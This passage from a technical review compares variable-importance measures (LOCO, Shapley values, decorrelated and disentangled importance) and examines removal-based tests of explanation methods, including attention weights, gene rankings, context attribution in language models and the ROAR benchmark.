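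The last entry in the table differs from the preprint, which prints $\gamma^2 d^2$. That can't be right, because the contributions must add up to the variance the inputs explain together. If all the inputs equal one variable $U$, the outcome is $(d-1)\gamma U + \varepsilon$, and the explained variance is $(d-1)^2\gamma^2$. Any one input predicts as well as all of them, so they are interchangeable and each gets an equal share of this total, $(d-1)^2\gamma^2/d$. With ten inputs and $\gamma = 1$, each share is 8.1 and the total is 81, but the printed expression would give $X_1$ alone 100.

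The same argument reproduces the printed $\beta^2/d$ in case 2. A more general formula earlier in the preprint also supports the correction. It covers one input of interest with $d$ companions, and for identical inputs with $\beta = 0$ it reduces to $\gamma^2 d^2/(d+1)$. This is the corrected result for $d + 1$ inputs instead of $d$, so the printed entry seems to be missing its divisor. The error doesn't affect the point of the example, because the Shapley value of an input whose coefficient is zero still grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

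In case 4, LOCO gives zero to $X_1$, which has no coefficient, but it also gives zero to $X_2$ and all the other inputs, which do have coefficients. If $\beta$ in case 2 equals $(d-1)\gamma$ in case 4, the two cases produce exactly the same data, so no measure computed from the data alone can rate $X_1$ important in one case and unimportant in the other.

Explaining a model is easier when its equation is known. Mean replacement then gives $X_1$ a contribution of $\beta$ times its distance from the mean in case 2 and zero in case 4.

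### What it costs to remove the correlation

The Shapley formula is respected in large part because of a proof that it alone satisfies a short list of axioms, including additivity and equal treatment of interchangeable inputs. Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that axioms for dividing the winnings of a game suit statistical models. The axioms refer to every subset of inputs, but most subsets make poor models, and they see no reason to care how an importance measure behaves on those. They also see no reason why importance should add up when inputs interact.

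Critics of Shapley values ask what a value of 7.2 would mean, whereas a LOCO importance of 7.2 is the increase in error from dropping the input. This objection goes a little too far, because a Shapley value of 7.2 is the average fall in error from adding the input, when inputs are added in random order. Few people's decisions depend on that average, though. The complaint about computation is easier to accept, since accurate estimates need a number of subsets proportional to the sample size, which can mean refitting a model thousands of times.

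"Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO" proposes three axioms to replace the Shapley axioms. An input's importance should be zero exactly when the best prediction doesn't depend on that input, should not be affected by the input's correlation with other inputs, and should equal the input's squared coefficient in a linear model. The paper acknowledges that the third axiom is debatable.

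A small change to LOCO satisfies the linear requirement. One divides by the part of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict:

$$\psi_j^{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\big]}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the best prediction from all inputs, and $\mu_{-j}$ is the best prediction without input $j$. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, dividing the importance of $0.19\beta^2$ by 0.19 restores $\beta^2$. In nonlinear models, the normalised version often reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it.

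For identical inputs the formula gives $0/0$. The preprint lists $\beta^2$ for case 2, which is correct only as the limit as the correlation approaches 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman are more careful when they discuss perfect correlation. A confidence interval would then be infinitely long, and they would rather report that they cannot estimate the importance than that the input is unimportant.

Decorrelated LOCO, which Verdinelli and Wasserman (2024), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, develop at length, goes further. It is the value that LOCO would take if the input were independent of the others and the outcome still depended on all of them in the same way:

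$$\psi_j^{\text{dec}} = \frac{\iint \big(\mu(x_j, x_{-j}) - \mu_0(x_{-j})\big)^2\, p(x_j)\, p(x_{-j})\, dx_j\, dx_{-j}}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)},$$

where $\mu_0(x_{-j})$ is the prediction averaged over all values of input $j$. The difference inside the square is a leave-covariate-out contribution under averaging out. The formula averages its square over imaginary cases that take input $j$ from one person and everything else from another.

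Correcting for correlation, which Verdinelli and Wasserman call "a Faustian bargain", makes the estimate depend on imaginary cases. In one simulation, the outcome is $5x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ is about $3x_1^2$. Combining $x_1 = 0$ from one case with $x_2 = 12$ from another produces a case that never occurs, so the fitted model has to extrapolate. The correct answer is 25, but the decorrelated estimate came out much too low. Errors in the fitted model also affect this estimate more directly. If the model is off by 10 percent, the resulting bias is of the order of 10 percent, compared with 1 percent for LOCO.

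In a linear model with 21 correlated inputs, ordinary random forests underestimated even the normalised leave-covariate-out contribution, and the underestimate grew as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to the residuals corrected the underestimate.

Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend normalised LOCO for general use and would keep Shapley values for special circumstances such as computer experiments, where the user controls how the inputs vary. They still recommend a slightly modified LOCO in the version published in *Statistical Science* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2024).

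### The case for sharing credit

Williamson and Feng, whom Verdinelli and Wasserman quote, draw the opposite conclusion from duplicated inputs. If two inputs carry the same useful information, LOCO gives both zero, while the Shapley value gives both the same positive amount. Williamson and Feng say the Shapley value "clearly" deals with correlation. Someone who asks which inputs carry information about the outcome will find the positive values more useful than two zeros.

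Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, give a less obvious example. The outcome is the product $zw$ plus noise, and a third input $q$ is a proxy for $z$. All three have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and $w$ is independent of the other two. With a correlation of 0.9 between $q$ and $z$, their formulas and the Shapley definition give these values:

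| Measure | $z$ | $w$ | $q$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO importance | 0.19 | 1 | 0 | 1.19 |
| Shapley value of the variance | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 | 1 |

The proxy $q$ adds nothing for someone who knows $z$. For someone who knows only $w$, it raises the explained variance from 0 to 0.81. Suppose $z$ is an expensive scan and $q$ a cheap blood test. A hospital that read only the LOCO row might drop both, since removing the scan alone lowers the explained variance by 0.19 and removing the blood test alone doesn't lower it at all. Removing both lowers it from 1 to 0. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen write that giving shared Shapley credit to a proxy "is not an error".

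They match each measure to a decision. LOCO importance suits deciding whether to add a measurement to those already available, and the variance an input explains alone suits finding a cheap substitute. They prefer the Shapley value when several correlated measurements capture the same thing and someone has to divide the credit among them.

LOCO also has a weakness unrelated to sharing, because it relies on one fitting procedure at a time. If several procedures predict equally well but use different inputs, refitting one of them does not show which inputs the others would use.

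Sharing credit among inputs is misleading when the aim is to find a short list that is enough to predict the outcome. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) considers a chain in which $x_1$ plus noise gives $x_2$, $x_2$ plus noise gives $x_3$, and $x_3$ plus noise gives the outcome, where $x_1$ and each noise term have variance 1. Once we know $x_3$, the other two inputs do not improve the prediction, yet $x_1$ and $x_2$ have Shapley values of $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac56$, compared with $\tfrac{11}{6}$ for $x_3$. The LOCO importances of the three inputs are 0, 0 and 1.

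Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average in the Shapley formula with the minimum, so that an input counts only if it helps no matter what order the inputs are added in. For the chain, this also gives 0, 0 and 1. The rule fails for an outcome that equals 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin is informative alone, so both minimums are zero, even though predicting the outcome requires both. Zheng and Raskutti rule out such cases by assumption.

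### What a nonzero importance proves

LOCO importance has one clear advantage over the Shapley value here because its zero has an exact statistical meaning. Ewald and colleagues prove that if LOCO importance is nonzero, the input and the outcome are conditionally dependent given all the other inputs, so someone who knows every other input could still learn something about the outcome from this one. The proof requires the best possible models with and without the input, under either squared error or cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability a model gave to the actual outcome.

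The converse holds for cross-entropy. An input with zero importance under that loss adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. Zheng and Raskutti state this for any strictly proper loss, meaning one that only the true probabilities minimise.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* shows that, under squared error, zero importance means only that an input doesn't change the best prediction of the average outcome. Suppose two couriers both take three days on average, but one is always punctual and the other is sometimes a week late. The choice of courier has zero importance because the best guess is three days for both, though it matters to anyone with a deadline. For a yes/no outcome, zero importance does mean that the input adds no information beyond the other inputs, because the average is the probability of "yes", which determines the whole distribution.

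These results describe how the inputs relate to the outcome, not how a particular model uses them. In the example of the two incomes, neither has any LOCO importance, but the model $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$ uses both. A nonzero importance also does not show that the input causes the outcome. The guarantee does not hold for imperfect models. In mlr-org's experiment, useless inputs got large positive and negative scores.

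Showing from data that a LOCO importance is zero is also difficult, because the usual confidence intervals break down as the true value approaches zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman know of no fully satisfactory replacement. They widen the interval by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the sample size, which keeps it valid but makes it less precise.

A zero contribution to one prediction proves much less than a zero LOCO importance, as the applicant with two reasons for refusal showed.

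### Disentangled feature importance

Wasserman returned to the problem in 2025 with Du and Roeder in *Disentangled Feature Importance*. Their method converts the correlated inputs into independent hidden variables and computes LOCO importance for those, so correlation can't distort it. It then passes the importance back to the original inputs according to how strongly each one responds to each hidden variable.

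For two inputs with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the conversion is

$$x_1 = \sqrt{0.8}\,u_1 + \sqrt{0.2}\,u_2, \qquad x_2 = \sqrt{0.2}\,u_1 + \sqrt{0.8}\,u_2.$$

Suppose the outcome is $5x_1$ plus noise. The hidden variable $u_1$ then explains a variance of 20, and $u_2$ explains 5. Passing these back with the weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives $x_1$ a score of $16 + 1 = 17$ and $x_2$ a score of $4 + 4 = 8$. The scores sum to 25, the whole explained variance. LOCO importance would be 9 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

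The Shapley values are also 17 and 8. Disentangled importance and Shapley values divide credit identically for any linear model with two normally distributed inputs of equal variance. Disentangled importance avoids refitting a model for many subsets, and in simulations it was much faster than sampling Shapley values. The two methods can differ when inputs interact, because disentangled importance counts the variance of a two-way interaction twice among the hidden variables, as LOCO does.

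The scores depend on how one constructs the hidden variables. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies, their common value has a variance of 1, and the outcome is three times that value. The paper puts all the information in one hidden variable and makes the other pure noise. Each copy then gets a score of 9, although the two inputs together explain only 9. With the symmetrical conversion above, each score approaches 4.5 as the correlation approaches 1. The paper accepts this dependence and compares it to the choice of a loss function or a reference value in other methods.

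The paper also cautions that a high disentangled importance score means an input carries predictive information, but not necessarily that a model needs it, since another input may carry the same information. The paper still considers LOCO appropriate for choosing inputs and presents disentangled importance as a complement. The method so far covers only squared error and whole populations, so it can't replace leave-covariate-out contributions as a reference for single predictions.

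### Removing inputs in groups

A simpler remedy is to leave out several inputs together. Removing both the bankruptcy and the missed payment changes the refusal to an approval, so the pair contributes 1. Removing both copies of income changes the prediction from 6 to 0 for all three models, whether by refitting or by mean replacement. For the hospital, the scan and the blood test have a joint LOCO importance of 1.

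To decide which inputs belong together, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with the input of interest, repeatedly adding the input most correlated with the group, and recomputing LOCO importance after each addition. They tried this on a model with three inputs that had correlations of 0.95 with one another. The ordinary LOCO importance was badly distorted for a single input, and less so as the group grew. The normalised version was less distorted by correlation but didn't rise steadily with the size of the group, which makes it harder to interpret.

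Correlation does not reveal the "or" rule, however. Bankruptcies and missed payments could be independent among applicants, and the model would still treat them as substitutes. Finding such pairs requires a search for groups that contribute more than their members do separately. A model with 32 inputs, like Hall's, has 496 pairs. If an applicant has three sufficient reasons for refusal, every pair would still get zero, so the search would have to include the 4,960 sets of three.

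A group's contribution also doesn't show how to divide credit among its inputs. Adding an unused input to the group containing the bankruptcy and the missed payment leaves the group's contribution at 1, so that number doesn't reveal which input is unused. Computing Shapley values with whole groups as the players divides credit between groups but not within them.

Sometimes existing knowledge of the field supplies the groups. *Disentangled Feature Importance* uses 832 features, describing the virus's outer envelope and other characteristics, to predict the resistance of 611 HIV samples to an antibody. Biologists had already sorted the features into 14 groups. The three highest-scoring groups were the sites where the antibody binds, the sites that vary with those, and sites linked to sugar molecules that affect the antibody. But these groups are correlated, so leaving out one group at a time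 could understate each group's importance, just as leaving out one input did.

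## Attention weights and gene scores judged by leaving inputs out

Researchers have long judged other kinds of explanation by removing inputs, even though this method handles redundant inputs poorly. The best-known example is a dispute about attention weights, which many language models produce as a by-product and which people often read as an explanation.

A network with attention first turns each word $t$ of a text into a list of numbers, $h_t$. It then gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, where the weights are positive and sum to 1, and makes its prediction from the weighted average:

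$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a list of learned coefficients, and $\sigma$ converts the resulting score into a probability. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) left words out of a text to test whether the words with the largest attention weights are the reasons for the prediction.

### Half the attention and no effect

Suppose a text has three words and each $h_t$ depends only on its own word. Write $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ for a word's own score, and $S$ for the overall score, which is the weighted average of the three. If we delete word $j$, the other weights grow in proportion until they sum to 1 again. The contribution of word $j$ to the score is then

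$$c_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \alpha_j}\,(s_j - S).$$

The gradient in the table is $\alpha_j s_j$, the rate at which the overall score changes as a word's numbers are scaled up with the attention weights held fixed.

| Word | Attention | Own score | Gradient | Leave-covariate-out contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Third | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.75 |

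The overall score is 1. The first word gets half of the attention but contributes nothing, because its score equals the overall score. The distance rule from the linear model applies here too, with the text's weighted average in place of the population mean. An attention weight shows how heavily a word counts in the average, but not whether the word raises or lowers it.

### Twelve tasks and a rank correlation

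Jain and Wallace compared whole rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of word pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the example, if we ignore signs, attention and deletion agree on only one pair out of three, so tau is $(1 - 2)/3 = -\tfrac13$. Attention and the gradient agree on two pairs, so their tau is $+\tfrac13$.

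The twelve tasks included deciding whether a film review is positive, whether a tweet mentions a drug's side effects, whether a hospital discharge summary belongs to a patient with diabetes, and whether one sentence follows from another. The main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions, so each $h_t$ also carries information about the surrounding words. For each text, Jain and Wallace deleted one word at a time, ran the model again, and measured the total variation distance between the old and new predictions:

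$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y, \hat y') = \tfrac12 \sum_i |\hat y_i - \hat y'_i|,$$

where the sum runs over the possible answers. With two possible answers, this is the absolute change in the probability, or in other words the leave-covariate-out contribution without its sign. Deleting a word requires no reference value, but it can leave a text with a different meaning, as when "not" disappears from "not good".

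The table gives the average tau between attention weights and each measure for half of the tasks. Where an entry is a range, it covers texts with different predicted answers.

| Task | Deletion, BiLSTM | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.33–0.34 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
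| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.43–0.44 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

Across the twelve tasks, Kendall's tau between attention and deletion ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. If there are no ties, the two methods put between 53 and 72 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

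Agreement was much higher in the averaging model, in which words do not affect one another's $h_t$. Part of that agreement is built in, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. A word's gradient in this model is therefore its attention weight multiplied by a factor that depends on the word.

Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave a prediction unchanged. For one film review, the BiLSTM gave a lot of attention to "waste" and predicted 0.01, which is clearly negative. The prediction was still 0.01 with different weights that emphasised "was". Shuffling the weights at random among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They concluded that nobody should present attention weights as the reasons for a prediction. They wrote that gradients and deletion, the measures they compared attention with,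 are not enough to interpret a network but at least have "known semantics".

### Explanations that also disagree with one another

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) applied the same standard to newer explanation methods. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of SHAP (Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP). DeepLIFT compares the activity inside a network with its activity for a reference input, and passes the differences back to the inputs. The five datasets covered film reviews, pairs of sentences where one may follow from the other, and pairs of questions that may be duplicates. For 500 texts from each dataset, the researchers explained the predictions of a BiLSTM and of DistilBERT, a small transformer.

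| Average Kendall's tau | BiLSTM | DistilBERT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the five methods | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Between those methods and attention | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The averages leave out two pairs of methods that agree because their algorithms are related. One of these pairs is integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP. For DistilBERT, the five methods agreed with one another even less than they agreed with attention. Agreement between two methods could also depend on the model. On sentences from film reviews, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

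Some of the disagreement came from how the methods were run. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, used a different implementation of LIME and 1,000 samples per text instead of 250. LIME's tau with integrated gradients for DistilBERT rose on all five datasets, for example from 0.19 to 0.29 on the film-review sentences, but overall agreement stayed low.

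Neely and colleagues argue that these numbers pose a dilemma. If there is one ideal explanation, and methods closer to it are better, then at most one of the five can be good. If a network's behaviour can be compressed into a ranking in many equally valid ways, then two faithful methods can disagree, and low agreement is not evidence about the quality of either. High agreement is also inconclusive, since methods can share an error. Neely and colleagues therefore urge researchers to stop judging attention by rank correlation, and in the 2022 version they ask whether any one method can serve as the standard for the rest.

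### Does the reply defeat leave-one-out?

One step in Jain and Wallace's argument against attention depends on the assumption that an explanation should describe the effect of deleting inputs. Without that assumption, they can't conclude from attention's disagreement with deletion that attention explains nothing.

Leave-one-out was not among the five methods, and their low agreement does not make its numbers less accurate. If deleting "waste" from the review raises the model's output from 0.01 to 0.30, anyone can confirm that by running the model twice, and it would remain true even if every other method ranked "waste" last. So attention weights are still a poor guide to which single words change the prediction when deleted, but this does not settle whether deleting single words is the right test. A review that calls a film both "dull" and "tedious" may get the same prediction when either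 word is deleted alone, just as the applicant with two reasons for refusal was still refused when either one was removed.

Deletion also avoids a problem with discrete inputs. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) explains a classifier that looks up a learned code for each of three genotypes, 0, 1 or 2. Integrated gradients is undefined on the genotypes themselves because the classifier has no value at 0.5 or 1.3. Replacing a genotype with its mean would have the same problem, but averaging it out would not.

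The 2022 paper recommends trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. This approach would help a content moderator find the offensive part of a post. But agreement with intuition is a weak test of what the network used, because a network can rely on words that no reader would think of.

Kendall's tau is a further problem for both sides of the dispute, because it counts every pair of words equally. For example, a 180-word review, about the average length for the whole film reviews, might contain ten words that matter and 170 whose individual deletion changes almost nothing. Two methods could both rank the ten first, in the same order, but order the other 170 at random. Of the 16,110 pairs of words, 14,365 consist of two unimportant words, so the expected tau is only $1{,}745/16{,}110 \approx 0.11$. Tau can therefore be low even when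 two methods agree completely about the words that matter, especially when the true explanation is sparse. Neely and colleagues planned to compare only the top-ranked words in later work, which would have been a fairer test.

### Ten genes per tumour type

An explanation can also be tested by removing the inputs it ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction suffers. Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, applied this method to a classifier that identifies 33 tumour types from the expression (activity) of 60,660 genes. The classifier's test accuracy was 93.1 percent.

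Grundy replaced the values of the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measured how much the classification margin fell. The margin is roughly the lead of one tumour type's score over its rivals. It is measured in logits, the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.

| How the ten genes were chosen | Fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
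| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Highest average expression | 17.1 |
| Plain gradient | under 1 |
| Random genes with similar expression | under 1 |

The untrained network's attributions produced about 70 percent of the fall that gradient times input produced. This should worry anyone who uses this test, because the network's coefficients are random, so its attributions contain no information about what the trained classifier learned. Choosing genes by average expression alone, without any network, produced about 60 percent.

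The distance rule from the linear model may explain why. Suppose gene A has a coefficient of 0.01 and lies 1,000 units above its replacement value, while gene B has a coefficient of 1 and lies half a unit above. Replacing A changes the score by 10, and replacing B changes it by 0.5. Ranking the genes by distance puts A first without using the coefficients, whereas ranking them by gradient puts B first. When a few inputs have enormous values, distance mostly determines which inputs change the score most.

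Multiplying by the input can have this effect in images too. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested integrated gradients on a network trained on random labels, which had nothing meaningful to learn. The results still showed the structure of the picture when the method included multiplication by the input, but looked like noise when that step was left out.

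Requiring an attribution to respond to unusual values therefore has a drawback. The plain gradient does no better on this test than a random choice of genes, but an explanation can do well mostly by picking out large values. A score of 20 logits is less impressive when compared with the result from an untrained network. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather and climate models, includes a similar safeguard. It replaces inputs with their training means in the order that integrated gradients ranks them, then compares the result with removing inputs by size and at random. It found some overlap between the largest inputs and the highest-ranked ones.

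The experiment also gives some support to judging rankings by removal. Grundy first tried a test more common in biology, checking whether the top-ranked genes match known gene signatures. Gradient times input gave 54 matches, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes with similar expression. But the untrained network and the ranking by average expression also beat the random genes, so a match with known biology doesn't show that an explanation reflects the classifier. Removal separated the trained network's rankings from both controls by at least 8.7 logits.

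The lists of marker genes were unstable. Lists from two networks that differed only in their random starting values had, on average, a Jaccard index of 0.23, which is the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of ten, that would mean fewer than four genes in common. One likely reason is that many genes indicate the same tissue, so each network can rely on a different few.

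Properties of the data also influence the scores obtained by leaving out one gene at a time. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) deleted single genes from the input of models trained on individual cells. Nuisance properties of the data accounted for 26.5 to 49.2 percent of the variance in the deletion scores of trained models, and for more than 93 percent in untrained models that average over all genes. The scores correctly describe how an untrained network responds, but a biologist could easily mistake such a pattern for something the model had learned. On synthetic data, the scores still carried some information, separating regulating genes from others with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.520 for a ranking by frequency and 0.5 for chance.

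Removal and another method sometimes disagree for a reason that neither can reveal. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction and the Limits of SHAP* (2026) trained models on 199 peptides (fragments of protein) from 173 different genes. SHAP rated the gene's name as very important to some models, but those models did not need it. With about one peptide per gene, a model can attach a separate weight to nearly every peptide, so changing the name can move the prediction a lot even if the name is useless for new peptides. The researchers tested this by shuffling the names among the peptides and retraining the models, and the gene's apparent importance failed the test. A leave-covariate-out contribution computed without retraining would also have made the name look important, because it too measures what happens when the name changes.

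### Leaving passages out of a prompt

People now often give a language model a question along with several documents, and want to know which documents shaped the answer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, take leave-one-out as the target for such explanations. If $R$ is the model's answer, $Q$ the question and $C$ the whole set of passages, passage $s_i$ gets

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

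Liu and colleagues score passages by their leave-covariate-out contributions, where the prediction is the log-probability of a fixed answer. Running a large model once per passage takes a lot of computation, so they approximate the scores, for example by using a small model in place of one with 70 billion parameters. They judge an approximation by whether it finds the few passages whose exact leave-one-out scores are unusually large, because earlier work suggests that only a few passages usually matter. They also found that the effect of removing a whole paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. Double counting and redundancy within paragraphs were apparently mild in their question-answering data, although a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the effect and the sum are equal.

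In a November 2026 experiment, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues computed the same kind of score for a small prompt (*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, 2026). They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct twelve short news items about unrelated subjects and asked what colour a new ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh item contained the answer, blue. They kept the model's answer fixed, removed each item in turn, and measured how the answer's log-probability changed. Removing the seventh item caused the largest fall.

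That is no surprise, and the purpose of the experiment was to test a shortcut for long prompts. Liaw and colleagues give each item a dial $w_i$ that runs from 0, where the model can attend to the item as usual, to 1, where it can't attend to it at all. If $\phi(w)$ is the log-probability of the answer, the effect of turning one dial all the way is

$$\phi(e_i) - \phi(0) = \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac12 \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \dots,$$

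where $e_i$ has a 1 for item $i$ and 0 for the rest, and all the derivatives are at $w = 0$. The gradient is the first term. An explanation based on it therefore approximates leave-one-out and ignores everything after that term, which is why it can understate the effect of a deletion.

Averaging over random directions gives the later terms for all items at once. Let $A$ be the matrix of second derivatives and $g$ a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $g_i (Ag)_i$ is then $A_{ii}$, because the terms that involve other items average to zero. Higher terms need a similar method with complex numbers. If the terms shrink fast enough, the number of model runs needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, regardless of prompt length. In the experiment, the estimated terms shrank over the four orders that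 Liaw and colleagues examined. They say that computing every score directly may be quicker with only twelve items.

Both papers treat the leave-one-out score as the quantity to estimate and don't try to show that it is the best explanation. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, object that the score can be close to zero for a passage that fully supports the answer, if the model learned the same fact in training. The passage and the model's memory are then each enough to produce the answer, like the bankruptcy and the missed payment. Removing both together solved the problem for the loan applicant, but there is no simple way to remove a fact from a trained model.

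Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods, including AttriBoT, by comparing models before and after further training on the relevant material. For one model, Llama 3 8B, the passage rankings before and after training overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call such attributions unfaithful. That is fair if an attribution should show which passages support the answer, but if it should show which passages the model needed, the ranking ought to change once the model has learned the facts.

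### Judging removal by removal

Trinh and colleagues also point out that the usual scores for these methods "are themselves removal-based". One common score removes a method's $k$ highest-ranked passages and measures how much the answer's log-probability falls. Grundy's test of ten genes has the same form.

For $k = 1$, the test is completely circular. It measures the leave-covariate-out contribution itself, so by definition no method can beat a ranking by that contribution. If the test removes inputs by replacing them with their means, it also favors explanations that use the same means as reference values.

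The advantage can disappear when $k$ is larger. Suppose the applicant with a bankruptcy and a missed payment also has a third input that the model doesn't use. All three leave-covariate-out contributions are zero, so a ranking based on them is random, and its top two inputs are the bankruptcy and the missed payment only one time in three. The Shapley values are ½, ½ and 0, so removing the top two always turns the refusal into an approval. A test that removes inputs in groups can therefore favour the Shapley value over leaving out one input at a time, even though both methods work by removal.

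A removal test is circular when someone uses it to conclude that one method gives better explanations in general. Liu and colleagues and Liaw and colleagues avoid this problem because they use exact leave-one-out scores to check approximations of those same scores.

Trinh and colleagues add the reverse test, in which they keep only the highest-ranked passages and measure how much of the accuracy gained from the full context the model recovers. The other half of their score is the share of that gain lost when those passages are removed. With one passage and Llama 3 8B, keeping only the passage ranked highest by TokenShapley, a method based on Shapley values, recovered 46 percent of the gain, but removing it lost only 6 percent, as expected if other passages could supply the same information. For AttriBoT, keeping the top passage recovered 25 percent and removing it lost 38 percent. Many of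 the scores for this model are multiples of one eighth, within rounding, so they may depend on small differences in accuracy.

*PICASO* (2025) avoids the circularity by measuring how precisely each method picks out the passages relevant to a question. Leaving one passage out of the full set was more precise than giving the model one passage at a time. This is independent evidence for leave-one-out, but the model may not use a relevant passage if it already learned the fact in training. Tests with known answers can check directly whether the model used a passage.

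A large fall may also not come entirely from the lost information. A liver tumour profile in which albumin and nine other liver genes have been replaced may be unlike any tissue in the classifier's training data, and that mismatch could account for part of a fall of 28.6 logits. Some researchers therefore retrain the model after removing the inputs.

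## Removing inputs and retraining: the ROAR experiment

If an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs loses much of its accuracy on photographs with nine tenths of the pixels painted over, part of the loss comes from the missing information and part from the unfamiliar kind of image. A removal test measures only the total loss. In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two effects by retraining the network after the removal. They named the procedure ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

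In its simplest comparison, the ROAR experiment trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The network classified 76.68 percent of clean images correctly. Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Lost information therefore accounts for at most 13 points of the original fall of about 76. The other 63 come from testing a network on images unlike those it learned from.

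A leave-covariate-out contribution replaces only one value. Turning one pixel grey hardly makes a photograph unlike the training data, but changing one value in a table can. For example, giving a ten-bedroom house the floor area of an average house describes a house that nobody has built, so a model's valuation of it is unreliable.

### How ROAR ranks explanation methods

ROAR works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images, and use an explanation method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
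2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. Do this for 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of the pixels.
3. For each percentage, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A steeper fall in accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet and two smaller image datasets, one of birds and one of food. For comparison, they removed pixels chosen at random or by a Sobel filter, which detects edges. Neither method uses the network, so any explanation of the network ought to outperform both.

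The best-known methods did worse than random removal. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network) did so on every dataset and at every percentage, and were no better than the edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages a method's scores over 15 noisy copies of the image, also did worse than random. Two close relatives of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

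Without retraining, accuracy falls quickly whichever pixels are removed. This had made the first three methods seem to work, since accuracy fell quickly when their top pixels were removed.

### Retraining explains a different model

Hooker and colleagues concede that the explanations describe the original network, not the retrained one. To defend retraining, they built a dataset with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the outcome, and fitted a least-squares model. They then removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would under a good ranking, but with retraining it did not fall until all twelve were gone.

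This result can also count against retraining. All 16 inputs share a common source of noise, and a model can use the twelve "uninformative" inputs to cancel it. A smaller example makes this easier to see. Suppose we want to predict $z$ from

$$x_1 = 2z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta,$$

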